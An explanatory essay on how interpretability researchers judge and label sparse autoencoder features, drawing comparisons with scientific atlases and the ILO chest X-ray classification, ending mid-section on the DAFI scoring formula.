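# Training and Calibrating the Judgment of Interpretability Researchers

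## What interpretability researchers have to judge

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through a long series of simple calculations. Its designers choose the layout of the calculations and the training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of adjustable numbers (the weights) that determine the result. Nobody decides in advance what each part will do, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. Many of their conclusions rest on judgments about whether a set of texts has something in common, what to call it, and how much to claim. Radiologists, pathologists and the makers of scientific atlases faced the same difficulty much earlier, when they had to get many people to read the same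 images in the same way.

### Activations, features and circuits

Most current work concerns language models, which read and write text. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers then update one after another. The model's activations are the values these numbers take while it processes a particular text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer, in which two kinds of component update the numbers. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun "it" refers to. Multilayer perceptrons transform the numbers at each position separately.

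Single neurons, each of which is one number among the activations, are awkward units to interpret because many of them respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to stand for something, such as a topic or a word type. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), links a feature to a concept only if the feature's activity predicts the presence of the concept and changing that activity changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Many papers use a looser definition, in which a feature is whatever pattern the extraction method returns.

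The usual extraction method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns from the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training lowers the sum

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The left-hand term measures the error of the rebuilding. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how heavily they count. The penalty pushes the SAE to account for each moment of the model's activity with a handful of features. In Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 models, the recommended settings leave roughly 30 to 60 features active at once, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. The SAE yields numbered patterns, and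 the names come afterwards.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. One of the best understood circuits continues a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, for example, the model should predict C. An early attention head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a later head uses that information to attend to C and makes C a more likely next token.

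Researchers test such an account by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one component's activations from the Italy run into the France run, and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces it. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance, and researchers have to decide whether that is enough to call the behaviour explained.

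### From activating examples to a claim

An invented example shows where a researcher has to make decisions. Suppose the researcher reads the 20 strongest activating examples for feature 9,214 of an SAE, which are the texts on which the feature is most active. In 17 of them, something happens later than planned, as in "The 9.40 to Leeds is running 25 minutes late," "Our flight moved to Thursday" and "Rain held up the start of play." The other three are a recipe, a line of computer code and a list of names.

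The researcher has to judge whether there is a pattern at all. Seventeen out of 20 looks like one, but the other three could be noise or signs of a second meaning. The pattern may also belong to the texts and be weak evidence of what the network learned. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs for networks with random, untrained weights score about as well on the standard measures of interpretability as SAEs for trained networks.

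The researcher then has to choose a label. "Train delays", "delays" and "events later than planned" all describe most of the examples. A label can be true but too general to identify its feature. McCann reanalysed 722 features from two language models that human experts had labelled with full access to the activation data. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and had given the label "plural nouns" to 101 features across 18 layers. On average, someone who knew a feature's label would still have to choose among about seven features. The experts seem to have been aware of the problem, since more than half of the 70 notes they attached contain hedges such as "mostly" or "mainly", and one reads "not sure if spurious".

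A label is also a prediction about texts that the researcher has not read. If feature 9,214 stands for delays, it should be active on a late train in any language the model understands. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested such predictions with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian rewording of it, and whose labels described content. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. Because he had chosen them for their response to English and Russian, that figure is an upper bound. The selection does not affect his comparison of the two Serbian alphabets, which convert into each other letter by letter. The features missed sentences in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the identical sentences in Latin script, a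 difference that nobody could have predicted from the labels.

So far the researcher has only observed the feature. To test whether it affects the output, they have to intervene. They can ablate 9,214 while the model reads about late trains and see whether it becomes less likely to continue with an apology or a new departure time, which it may not. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a celebrated "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. A component can track a concept closely even if the network doesn't need it, for example because other components carry the same information.

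Last, the researcher must decide how strong a claim the evidence justifies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) uses the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither finding shows that these activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. Even stronger evidence is needed to claim that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt. By this standard, activating examples alone support only a claim of correlation, even if the label based on them suggests more.

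Interventions can also fail to settle what a neuron represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the Spanish masculine article "el". In the training texts, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and every example and ablation on such texts would fit both readings. The model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, only if the neuron represents "doctor".

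### Qualitative judgment and falsifiable claims

Researchers disagree about how soon they should try to replace each of these decisions with a measurement. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that a young science needs qualitative results more than researchers from mature fields tend to expect. For example, someone had to see cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Researchers in mature fields can rely on summary numbers because they have already narrowed the possible explanations to a few, and a well-chosen number can decide between them. Interpretability researchers have not narrowed them down yet, and the right explanation may be one nobody has thought of. A nineteenth-century physicist testing theories of why the Sun shines would have left out the right one, because nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions.

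Anscombe's quartet is the standard illustration of how summary statistics can hide differences in data. It consists of four small sets of paired numbers with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. On a graph, the first is a loose cloud around a sloping line, the second is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical stack with a single point far off to the side. Olah and Jermyn add an example from their own work. They tried a version of the SAE sparsity penalty that uses the tanh function, which levels off for large values. The summary statistics looked very promising, but when they read through the features, they found that the statistics had misled them. The metric didn't reflect the property they cared about, and measuring it more precisely would not have fixed that.

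Olah and Jermyn propose judging whether a qualitative observation is trustworthy by the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope pass this test, and would pass even if he had left out hundreds of dull specimens. The weights between curve detectors, neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines, also pass. They also concede that with qualitative research it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself".

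Leavitt and Morcos had devoted a paper to that danger four years earlier. They argue that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful to it, and that inspecting examples by eye can lead researchers to cherry-pick or to see what they expect. Their main example is the saliency map, a heat map laid over an image to show which parts mattered to the network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, and people found them convincing because people also notice edges.

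Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating claims that could turn out false. Nobody can test the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, because it's unclear what would count against it. They revise it to predict that ablating neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also add a rival prediction for the case in which the network relies on patterns across many neurons instead. A similarly testable claim about feature 9,214 would be that ablating it makes apologies less likely after a sentence about a late train but doesn't change the continuation after a sentence about a punctual one.

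The two papers hardly differ on saliency maps. Olah and Jermyn exclude them from the signal of structure because most of their structure comes from the original image, and Leavitt and Morcos still accept intuition as a starting point for hypotheses. The papers disagree about what to do when no trusted measure exists. The tanh episode is a fair warning against measuring too early, but the signal of structure mainly helps researchers judge whether there is a pattern. It helps much less in choosing between "delays" and "train delays", and few of the thousands of features in an SAE are as striking as Hooke's cells. For everyday labelling, requiring falsifiable claims seems safer. The field has only partly met that requirement. Lee and colleagues find that methods based on intervention come closer than older visualisations did, but many of the features they examine affect several behaviours at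 once, or affect one input but not a similar one.

### Agreement, accuracy and calibrated confidence

If interpretability research is going to keep relying on judgment, the quality of that judgment matters, and it has three properties. One is agreement, which is how often observers (the people or AI models who make the judgments) give the same answer. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a study of an automated system for explaining features, two people rated the plausibility of 40 explanations and came within one point of each other on 92.5% of them. When they chose a relation label for the same features, they matched on 70%, with a kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, of 0.576. These figures measure only how similar the two people's judgments were, so both could have found a wrong explanation plausible.

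Accuracy is how often an observer is right, which can be measured only when someone knows the answer. An observer's confidence is calibrated when their stated certainty matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are correct.

An invented example shows how agreement, accuracy and calibration differ. Anna and Ben each judge whether the label fits for 100 features whose true answers the testers know. They give the same answer on 95, but both are wrong on 30 of those, and Anna gets 68 right overall. She is much less accurate than her agreement with Ben suggests. If she also reports being 90% sure every time, she is badly overconfident. Carla gets 68 right too, but she is 90% sure on 50 features, of which she gets 45 right, and 46% sure on the other 50, of which she gets 23 right. Her answers are far more useful than Anna's because a colleague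 can see which half to check.

Researchers also use "calibrating" to mean bringing observers' thresholds into line with one another. An observer who requires 19 fitting examples out of 20 will reject the delay pattern in feature 9,214, while one who requires only 15 will accept it. Both have seen the same thing in the texts and differ only in how much evidence they require.

### The number of features

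The number of features makes all of this harder. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists 16,384 in one SAE for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Google generally recommends a width of 64k or 256k for its newer SAEs, and 256k means 262,144 features. At five minutes per feature, one person working 40 hours a week would need about eight months to review 16,384 features and more than ten years to review 262,144. Covering a whole model multiplies the work again. Karne used 16,384-feature SAEs on all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, for a total of just over a million features.

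AI models therefore write most labels now. A language model reads a feature's activating examples and proposes a short description. With *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) released open software that writes and scores such descriptions. Barez and colleagues want these systems to report calibrated confidence, and consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence. They also suggest that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For an SAE with 262,144 features, that is about 13,000 explanations to review, or roughly half a year of one expert's time at five minutes each.

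## Choosing the reference examples

To judge features by the same standard, researchers must choose examples to learn from. Makers of scientific atlases have faced this choice since the sixteenth century. Their atlases contain pictures of things such as bones, plants or stars, which teach members of a field what to look for and what to call it. Daston and Galison (1992) point out in *The Image of Objectivity* that an atlas has to standardise the objects as well as the observers. No two livers are alike, so anatomists need a few agreed pictures of livers before they can compare their observations. The atlas maker can print an idealised liver that matches no actual one, a single liver exactly as it came out of the body, or a range of livers that an expert considers instructive.

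### Truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment

Daston and Galison (2007), in *Objectivity*, connect these options with three ideals of how a scientist ought to see. The eighteenth-century ideal was truth-to-nature, and their main example is the atlas of the human skeleton and muscles that Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published in 1747. To make the drawings accurate, Albinus cleaned and propped up a skeleton and checked the position of its bones against a thin man who stood naked beside it. He then set up two grids at different distances, through which his artist copied the skeleton square by square. Albinus started from a well-proportioned male specimen of middle height but corrected the drawing wherever he found the specimen imperfect, so the printed figure shows a skeleton that never existed. He saw no conflict between accuracy and these corrections,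 because he took the perfect skeleton to be the real subject and thought that only someone who had studied many skeletons could know what it looked like.

From the mid-nineteenth century, scientists came to distrust such improvements, including their own. Their new ideal, mechanical objectivity, required them to keep their opinions out of their images. The physiologist Otto Funke drew the yellow fringe at the edge of his microscope's field even though he knew the lens had produced it. The pathologist Erwin Christeller, in his 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs, left the torn edges of his tissue slices visible, which showed readers that he had tidied nothing. He advised colleagues to send their specimens straight to the publisher for purely mechanical reproduction, but he supervised his own photographers and engravers throughout and gave them detailed instructions.

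In the twentieth century some scientists concluded that faithful copies could mislead. Galison (2014), in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, gives the example of a 1960s X-ray atlas of the skull by Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer. A dangerous lesion could be invisible against its background in an unaltered X-ray, so Schwartz and Golthamer modified the images to bring out what a radiologist needs to see. Daston and Galison call this ideal trained judgment. Schwartz and Golthamer wanted to show a tumour in a particular skull, whereas Albinus would have looked for the perfect form behind all tumours. An ordinary expert can acquire trained judgment through an apprenticeship, though Albinus's method required a sage.

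Historians have questioned how much this scheme covers. A reviewer of the book in American Scientist (2008) pointed out that scientists also pursued objectivity through statistics, which other historians have shown to be just as important as images. The chronology is also loose. William Hunter printed portraits of individual dissected bodies in 1774, long before photography, and field guides still show an idealised bird. Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared a Nobel Prize in 1906 for their work on nerve cells, and Cajal could hardly stay seated while Golgi showed drawings that Golgi himself called "semi-schematic". Daston and Galison accept most of this, since they describe the sequence as a tendency and expect the ideals to coexist. The neglect of statistics matters more for training observers, because a history of ideals explains how experts thought they should look at things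 but doesn't measure how often they were right.

### Two atlases for the trained eye

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and shows it as a stack of wavy lines. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger published the first human EEG in 1929. Frederic and Erna Gibbs, working in Boston with William Lennox, soon connected particular waves with particular disorders. *Psychomotor seizures, Penfield, Gibbs, Bailey and the development of anterior temporal lobectomy* recounts their study of twelve children, begun in late 1934, which found that the brief absences of petit mal epilepsy go with a spike and a slow wave that repeat three times a second. Few doctors had seen enough recordings to recognise such patterns, and EEG laboratories were about to multiply.

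*Atlas of electroencephalography* (Gibbs and Gibbs, 1941) contains 221 large pages of text and illustrations. In the preface, the Gibbses promised to help readers see at a glance what had taken others many hours to find. They recommended measuring wherever possible, but they considered a "seeing eye" an electroencephalographer's most valuable instrument and said that nobody was competent without one. They compared this skill to telling members of two peoples apart by sight, which they thought often worked better than any set of body measurements.

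The comparison assumes that the glance is right. Someone who studies the atlas learns to read recordings as the Gibbses did, and would also learn their mistakes, including at least one later category that turned out to be wrong. Readers also need to know what recordings from healthy brains look like. The enlarged edition of the atlas, published from 1950 onwards, opens with a volume on methodology and controls before turning to epilepsy.

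The *Atlas of Stellar Spectra* by Morgan, Keenan and Kellman (1943) relied on the eye just as much, but with better means of checking it. A spectrum is a star's light spread out by wavelength, with dark lines and bands that depend on the star's temperature, size and composition. The atlas has 55 prints and classifies stars in two ways. The spectral type, a letter and a number such as A0 or G2, follows temperature. The luminosity class, a Roman numeral, runs from I for supergiants to V for stars like the Sun. To classify a new star, an astronomer estimates its type, determines its luminosity class, and then refines the type by comparing the spectrum with those of standard stars of similar luminosity. The standards alone define the classes. The Sun is a standard for G2 V and Vega for A0 V, and a new star belongs to the class whose standards it most resembles.

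The atlas says of this procedure that "nothing is measured", because no fixed ratio between two lines could define a class for every observatory. A line that gets stronger with luminosity in one spectral type can get weaker in another. Some of the most useful features show up only when the instrument spreads the light a little, and others only when it spreads the light a lot. The atlas compares classification to recognising a face, where the observer takes in everything at once and can't always say which features led to the judgment.

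Morgan, Keenan and Kellman used independent measurements as well as resemblance to define the classes. Other astronomers had measured the colours of many bright stars, which indicate temperature, and had calculated the true brightness of some of them from their distances. Astronomers who classify by eye are therefore using categories that have been checked against other data. Researchers who label features rarely have comparable measurements, so an atlas of features that simply copied the stellar atlas would lack its main safeguard.

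The atlas concentrates on "normal" stars. Keenan (1985), in *The MK Classification and Its Calibration*, sorted 426 fairly cool stars of intermediate and high luminosity and found that 269 had the same general composition as the Sun. A system limited to such stars would leave out more than a third of his sample, although he warned that the sample was not free of bias. For the other stars, Morgan wanted a separate system for each peculiar group, with its own standards, but Keenan preferred to add an index of chemical composition to the existing classes. His reason was that the cooler stars form a continuous sequence from very weak metal lines to strong ones, so any border between normal and peculiar would cut through it.

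They also had to decide how many standards to use. The 1943 atlas generally used several stars to define a class. Morgan later preferred a single star for each class, because slightly different standards blur the category they are supposed to define. Relying on one star is risky if its spectrum changes, and Keenan warned that astronomers couldn't count on supergiants or the cooler stars to keep the same spectrum even over a human lifetime. He wanted as many standards as possible, well spread over the sky.

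### The range of the normal

The radiologist Rudolf Grashey published an atlas of X-ray images of healthy people that went through six printings between 1905 and 1939. A doctor who has seen only typical skeletons may mistake a harmless oddity for a disease, particularly when the patient has come in with pain. Grashey therefore featured the most striking of the rare but harmless variants prominently. He called these pictures "wanted posters" because doctors had to be able to recognise the variants on sight. The pictures marked the outer limits of the normal range, which no single picture could represent.

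X-rays needed this treatment more than drawings did. Some parts of the body leave no trace on the plate, some marks on the plate correspond to nothing a surgeon would find, and a small shift of the tube can make one outline disappear and another appear. Daston and Galison discuss Grashey under mechanical objectivity because he avoided retouching and reported the few cases in which he had added a contour. But he still used his own judgment to choose the variants, and his readers had to use theirs to decide whether a new image lay within the limits he had marked, because mechanical reproduction removed the artist's hand without providing a rule for reading the image.

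A single expert like Grashey may have an unusual idea of what is normal. The Pathology Imagebase, a reference collection set up by the International Society of Urological Pathology, uses a panel instead. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far its glands have lost their normal shape, and they often disagree about the middle grades. A panel member uploads photographs of a biopsy, and the others vote on the grade without seeing one another's votes. The photographs enter the collection only if at least two-thirds of the voters agree. In *Utility of Pathology Imagebase for Standardisation of Prostate Cancer Grading* (2018), Egevad and colleagues reported that 50 of 90 prostate cancer cases met this threshold with a panel of 24 specialists.

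The vote protects learners from one person's habits, but it also removes the 40 cases on which specialists disagreed. The panel agreed most on the lowest grade, so a learner who studies only the admitted images gets the least help with the harder distinctions. The photographs also don't teach learners to search a whole slide for the area that matters, which pathologists have to do at work. And agreement among specialists doesn't prove that the grade predicts how the cancer will develop. Publishing the rejected cases in a separate section with their votes would easily fill the first of these gaps. A learner who sees that 13 specialists chose one grade and 11 chose the next knows that the case lies near the border between those two grades.

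### Interpretability's own collections

Interpretability researchers have built collections that work like atlases, usually without an expert to pick the specimens. The best-known early example appears in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), published when most such work concerned image classifiers. The researchers mapped InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "fireboat" and "wok". They ran a million random training photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. A program then arranged the resulting million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each square, and generated an artificial image for each square that would produce roughly that average.

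The activation atlas uses randomly sampled photographs, so nobody picked favourites, but its pictures are still idealised. They are synthetic images that show averages, much like Francis Galton's composite portraits. In the 1870s, Galton exposed one photographic plate to the faces of many criminals to obtain "the" criminal face without an artist's interference. His procedure was mechanical, but the resulting portrait showed nobody in particular.

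Its makers also had to choose the layer and the grid size, and they warn that the wrong size can hide important features in the averages. They tried grouping the activations with standard clustering methods, but rejected the results partly because the images looked worse to them and were harder to interpret. The people in the atlas have rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues attribute to the training photographs.

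An idealised picture can still lead to a real discovery. In one comparison, Carter and colleagues noticed a pattern that seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its answer to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each and got the intended wrong answer about two times in five. The atlas had led them to errors that nobody had thought to look for. But finding errors is not the same as teaching people to read the network, and a later experiment found that natural images help people predict a network's responses better than synthetic ones do.

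The website Neuronpedia is the nearest thing to an atlas for language models. A typical page gives a feature's label, a chart of how often the feature reaches each strength, and a list of texts in which it is active. A computer sorts the list by the feature's strength in each text, strongest first, and no editor selects good specimens.

The features come from released SAE dictionaries, which are sets of trained SAEs such as Google's Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope, its counterpart for Alibaba's Qwen models. Galison calls databanks of this kind, from which other people make atlases, "meta-atlases". His example is the Visible Human Project, which contains thin digital slices of the bodies of one man and one woman. Medical scientists can turn, colour and dissect these bodies on a screen, but there are still only two of them. The makers of an SAE dictionary choose the model, the layers, the number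 of features, how many may be active at once, and the training texts. A dictionary of a different size would divide the same activity differently, so the result is not an inventory of the model's concepts, though a researcher browsing it can easily take it for one.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Sorting by strength seems as impartial as Christeller's camera. Yet it gives an idealised picture, because a feature's strongest activations are usually its clearest and they are only a tiny fraction of the total. Suppose that feature 9,214, the invented "delays" feature, is active at 50,000 places in a collection of texts, with strengths between 0 and 100. A patient researcher reads all of them and obtains these figures:

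| Strength | Number of places | Share about delays |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 200 | 85% |
| 60–80 | 800 | 75% |
| 40–60 | 2,000 | 60% |
| 20–40 | 7,000 | 40% |
| 0–20 | 40,000 | 10% |

Of the 20 strongest examples, 17 are about delays, so "delays" looks like an excellent label. Of 20 places drawn at random, only three or four would have concerned delays, and most of the others would have been weak activations on timetables, dates and the word "finally". Four examples from each band would have included about 11 about delays. All three samples are fair descriptions of the feature, but a researcher who has seen only the strongest examples will be far too confident in the label.

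The label still fits poorly if weak activations count for less. When each place is weighted by its strength, using the middle of each band, the share about delays rises from 18% to only about 31%, because the top band is so small. Giving weak activations less weight is reasonable if they hardly affect the model, which researchers can test by removing them and checking whether the output changes.

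The strongest examples may not even be good ideals. Albinus had looked at other skeletons for years before he corrected his own, so he would have noticed an odd one. A program that sorts examples by strength doesn't check for odd ones. If one web page repeats "delayed" forty times, copies of that page may fill the top of the list, which would then show more of an exaggeration than a typical case.

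Drawing from every band avoids both problems, because it shows where the pattern fades and what replaces it. The open labelling software from Paulo and colleagues can choose examples this way. The display should also state how many places each band contains. Without those numbers, four examples from the top band and four from the bottom look equally important, although in this case the bottom band is 200 times as large. A purely random sample would give the right proportions, but it might contain no strong examples.

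### What to include in a reference set

The maker of a reference set for training observers has to choose features as well as the texts that illustrate them. The older atlases suggest four kinds of material.

Typical cases come first, since beginners need to see what a category looks like before they meet the exceptions. For "delays" these might be the late train and the postponed flight, preferably from the middle of the range as well as the top. A few anchor examples for each category are better than dozens because, as Morgan argued, slightly different standards blur the border. Each anchor also needs an exact address that includes the model, layer and SAE, since feature 9,214 in one SAE will be something else in the next release. Unlike Keenan's stars, the weights of a released model stay the same.

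Borderline cases help most in getting people to apply the same threshold. For example, "We moved the meeting forward to Tuesday" describes a change of plan without a delay, and "the train now leaves at 10.05" may or may not imply a delay. An expert can propose such cases, but panel members should vote on them independently, as in the Pathology Imagebase. The set should keep the cases that split the panel and show the votes, so that learners don't have to guess which answer the teacher prefers when experts can't agree on whether a feature deserves the label.

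Examples of normal variation serve the same purpose as Grashey's wanted posters. A feature for delays may be active on a Russian sentence, an error message about a slow server or a cricket report, and an observer who has seen only English railway announcements could think these show a second meaning. The makers of the set have to look for such variants deliberately, since the strongest examples may all come from one kind of text. They will also face Keenan and Morgan's dispute. If a feature responds to delays in prose and to the command "sleep" in computer code, they can give it a broad label with a note about code, or treat the two uses as separate categories. The broad label with a note seems better if intermediate cases connect the two uses. Otherwise, separate categories seem better.

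Cases with no pattern are the easiest to forget, because people usually collect examples that mean something. If every feature in the training set has a good label, observers will learn to always expect one, and a person who looks long enough can nearly always find something in common among twenty unrelated texts. A simple way to make a case with no pattern is to take one text from each of twenty unrelated features and present them as examples of a single feature. The correct answer is then "no pattern", and observers should see such cases often enough to feel free to give that answer.

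## Defining categories and writing the rating rules

Researchers who have studied a good reference set still have to rate features that match none of the examples exactly. Without shared rules, two of them can treat the same doubtful case differently. Rating rules specify how to compare a new case with the examples, how to settle doubtful cases and what to write down. Doctors who read chest X-rays for dust disease have used and revised such rules since 1950.

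### The ILO classification of chest X-rays

Miners, stonecutters and other workers who breathe in dust for years can develop a pneumoconiosis, a lung disease that often appears on X-rays as many small spots or irregular marks. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, publishes a classification that lets doctors in different countries describe these X-rays in the same terms. It consists of a set of standard X-rays and a short book of guidelines. According to the guidelines (ILO, 2011), the classification covers only what a reader can see on the X-ray. It doesn't define diseases or determine who should receive compensation, and no appearance on an X-ray is unique to dust exposure. Two doctors can therefore agree on how to describe an X-ray even if they disagree about the cause.

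The reader mainly judges profusion, which is how densely the small marks (up to 10 mm across) fill the affected parts of the lungs. The scale has four categories, from 0 (none, or too few for category 1) to 3, and standard X-rays show a typical case of each. The reader compares the new X-ray with the standards, chooses the closest category, and then records whether they seriously considered a neighbouring one. An X-ray placed in category 2 gets 2/2 if it clearly resembles that standard, or 2/1 if the reader seriously considered category 1. X-rays that are very obviously clear get 0/–, and those with more marks than the standard for category 3 get 3/+. Each category has three steps (2/1, 2/2 and 2/3 for category 2), so the full scale has twelve.

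An X-ray about halfway between the standards for categories 1 and 2 is rated either 1/2 or 2/1. If one doctor writes 1/2 and another writes 2/1, the notation shows that they made nearly the same judgment. With only the four categories, their disagreement would look as large as one between 1/0 and 2/3.

The ILO calls the twelve steps "arbitrary divisions" of a continuum, since there is no physical border in the lungs between 1/2 and 2/1. The steps are still informative. Studies have related the readings to the amount of dust workers were exposed to, the amount found in coal miners' lungs after death, and death rates among miners and asbestos workers.

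In the guidelines, the standard X-rays override the written definitions for profusion and for the shape and size of small marks. For large marks the text overrides the X-rays, so a single mark belongs in category A if its longest dimension is more than 10 mm and no more than about 50 mm. This makes sense because a reader can measure one large mark with a ruler but would struggle to describe the density of hundreds of faint ones in words. Rules for features could also rely on text for some judgments and examples for others. "At least 15 of the 20 sampled texts" is easy to write down, but raters probably need examples to learn what counts as a loose fit to "delays".

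Much of the text deals with awkward cases. If some zones of the lungs have far fewer marks than others, the reader ignores any zone three or more steps below the densest. With zones at 1/1, 1/2, 2/1 and 2/2, the reader leaves out the 1/1 zone and averages the rest. When there are two kinds of marks, the reader writes two letters with the more common kind first, so q/t means mostly medium-sized round marks with a significant number of irregular ones.

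The current edition dates from 2022, and the German accident insurer BG ETEM distributes it with an introduction for German doctors. The edition includes codes for other findings, some of which imply a diagnosis, such as "ca" for cancer. Readers should understand each code as if "suspect" or a similar phrase came before it.

For this edition, the ILO replaced nearly all its old standards with images from digital X-ray machines. Eighteen expert readers independently classified more than 100 candidate images, then met for three days in Turin in 2018 to choose the new set. They looked for images that would perform as much like the old standards as possible, because a stricter or laxer set would have made new surveys hard to compare with earlier ones. They found no suitable image for one rare type of mark, so they kept the old standard.

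An earlier trial had shown that such care was necessary, because merely rearranging the reference images changed some readers' judgments. The ILO wanted to cut sections out of 15 existing standards and combine them on five sheets. With NIOSH, the US institute that certifies X-ray readers, it tested the sheets on 40 physicians in ten countries. Disagreement between readers did not increase, but some readers reported large marks slightly less often, and some described small marks as irregular more often. These shifts were small compared with the usual differences between readers.

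### Early scoring rules for features

In 2023 Nick Turner and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote a rubric for judging how interpretable a feature is. The rater looks at examples from eleven levels of activation strength, and at the tokens that the feature promotes, meaning those it makes the model more likely to produce next. After settling on an interpretation, the rater awards points:

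| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the tokens on which the feature is active fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, is there a clear difference in size between their effects and those of the tokens that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the one-point question applies only if the promoted tokens fit imperfectly. Jermyn scored 412 samples, each from one level of strength, for 162 features and single neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis.

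The team also randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. An automated test that checked only how well explanations predicted activations gave these meaningless features a higher median score than the real ones. Jermyn's scores favoured the real features, partly because the meaningless ones got no points on the question about promoted tokens.

The rubric's weakness is that it adds up the points. An interpretation that is completely wrong about the promoted tokens can still score 11 if the rater is certain of it, the activating tokens fit it perfectly and it is very specific. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. Because confidence adds points, an overconfident rater will also score the same feature higher than a cautious one. The rubric doesn't explain how a 1 differs from a 2, and it includes no standard features for comparison. That mattered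 less with a single rater, but a second one would have had to guess how Jermyn chose between adjacent scores.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026; first published online in 2024) used a simpler scale and had an AI model, Claude 3 Opus, apply it. The model read a feature's description and a passage on which the feature was active, then rated how well they matched. A 0 meant that the description was irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 3 meant that it cleanly identified the highlighted text. Grades of 1 and 2 covered looser or more distant connections. The model rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features. The strongest activations of one feature were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments.

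Describing each grade in words makes the scale easier for others to use, and comparing the grades with activation strength shows where a label stops fitting. But the scale covers only texts on which the feature is active. A feature that activated on only one in ten mentions of the bridge could still get a 3 every time. Templeton and colleagues also chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results are little evidence of how well the scale works on difficult ones.

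### DAFI's three scores

*From Input to Output* sets stricter rules for DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), an AI agent that explains SAE features and revises its explanations. Each explanation describes what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two connect. In the paper's example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so it links mentions of cats to affectionate language. The label "cats" would be correct but leave out what the feature promotes. DAFI scores the three parts separately, and an explanation passes only if all three pass.

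To score the description of what activates the feature, a language model writes two kinds of test text. Positive examples fit the description and should activate the feature. Boundary examples are close in meaning but fall outside the description, and should leave the feature inactive. Coverage, C, is the share of positive examples that activate the feature, and boundary rejection, B, is the share of boundary examples that don't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

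S = 2CB / (C + B)

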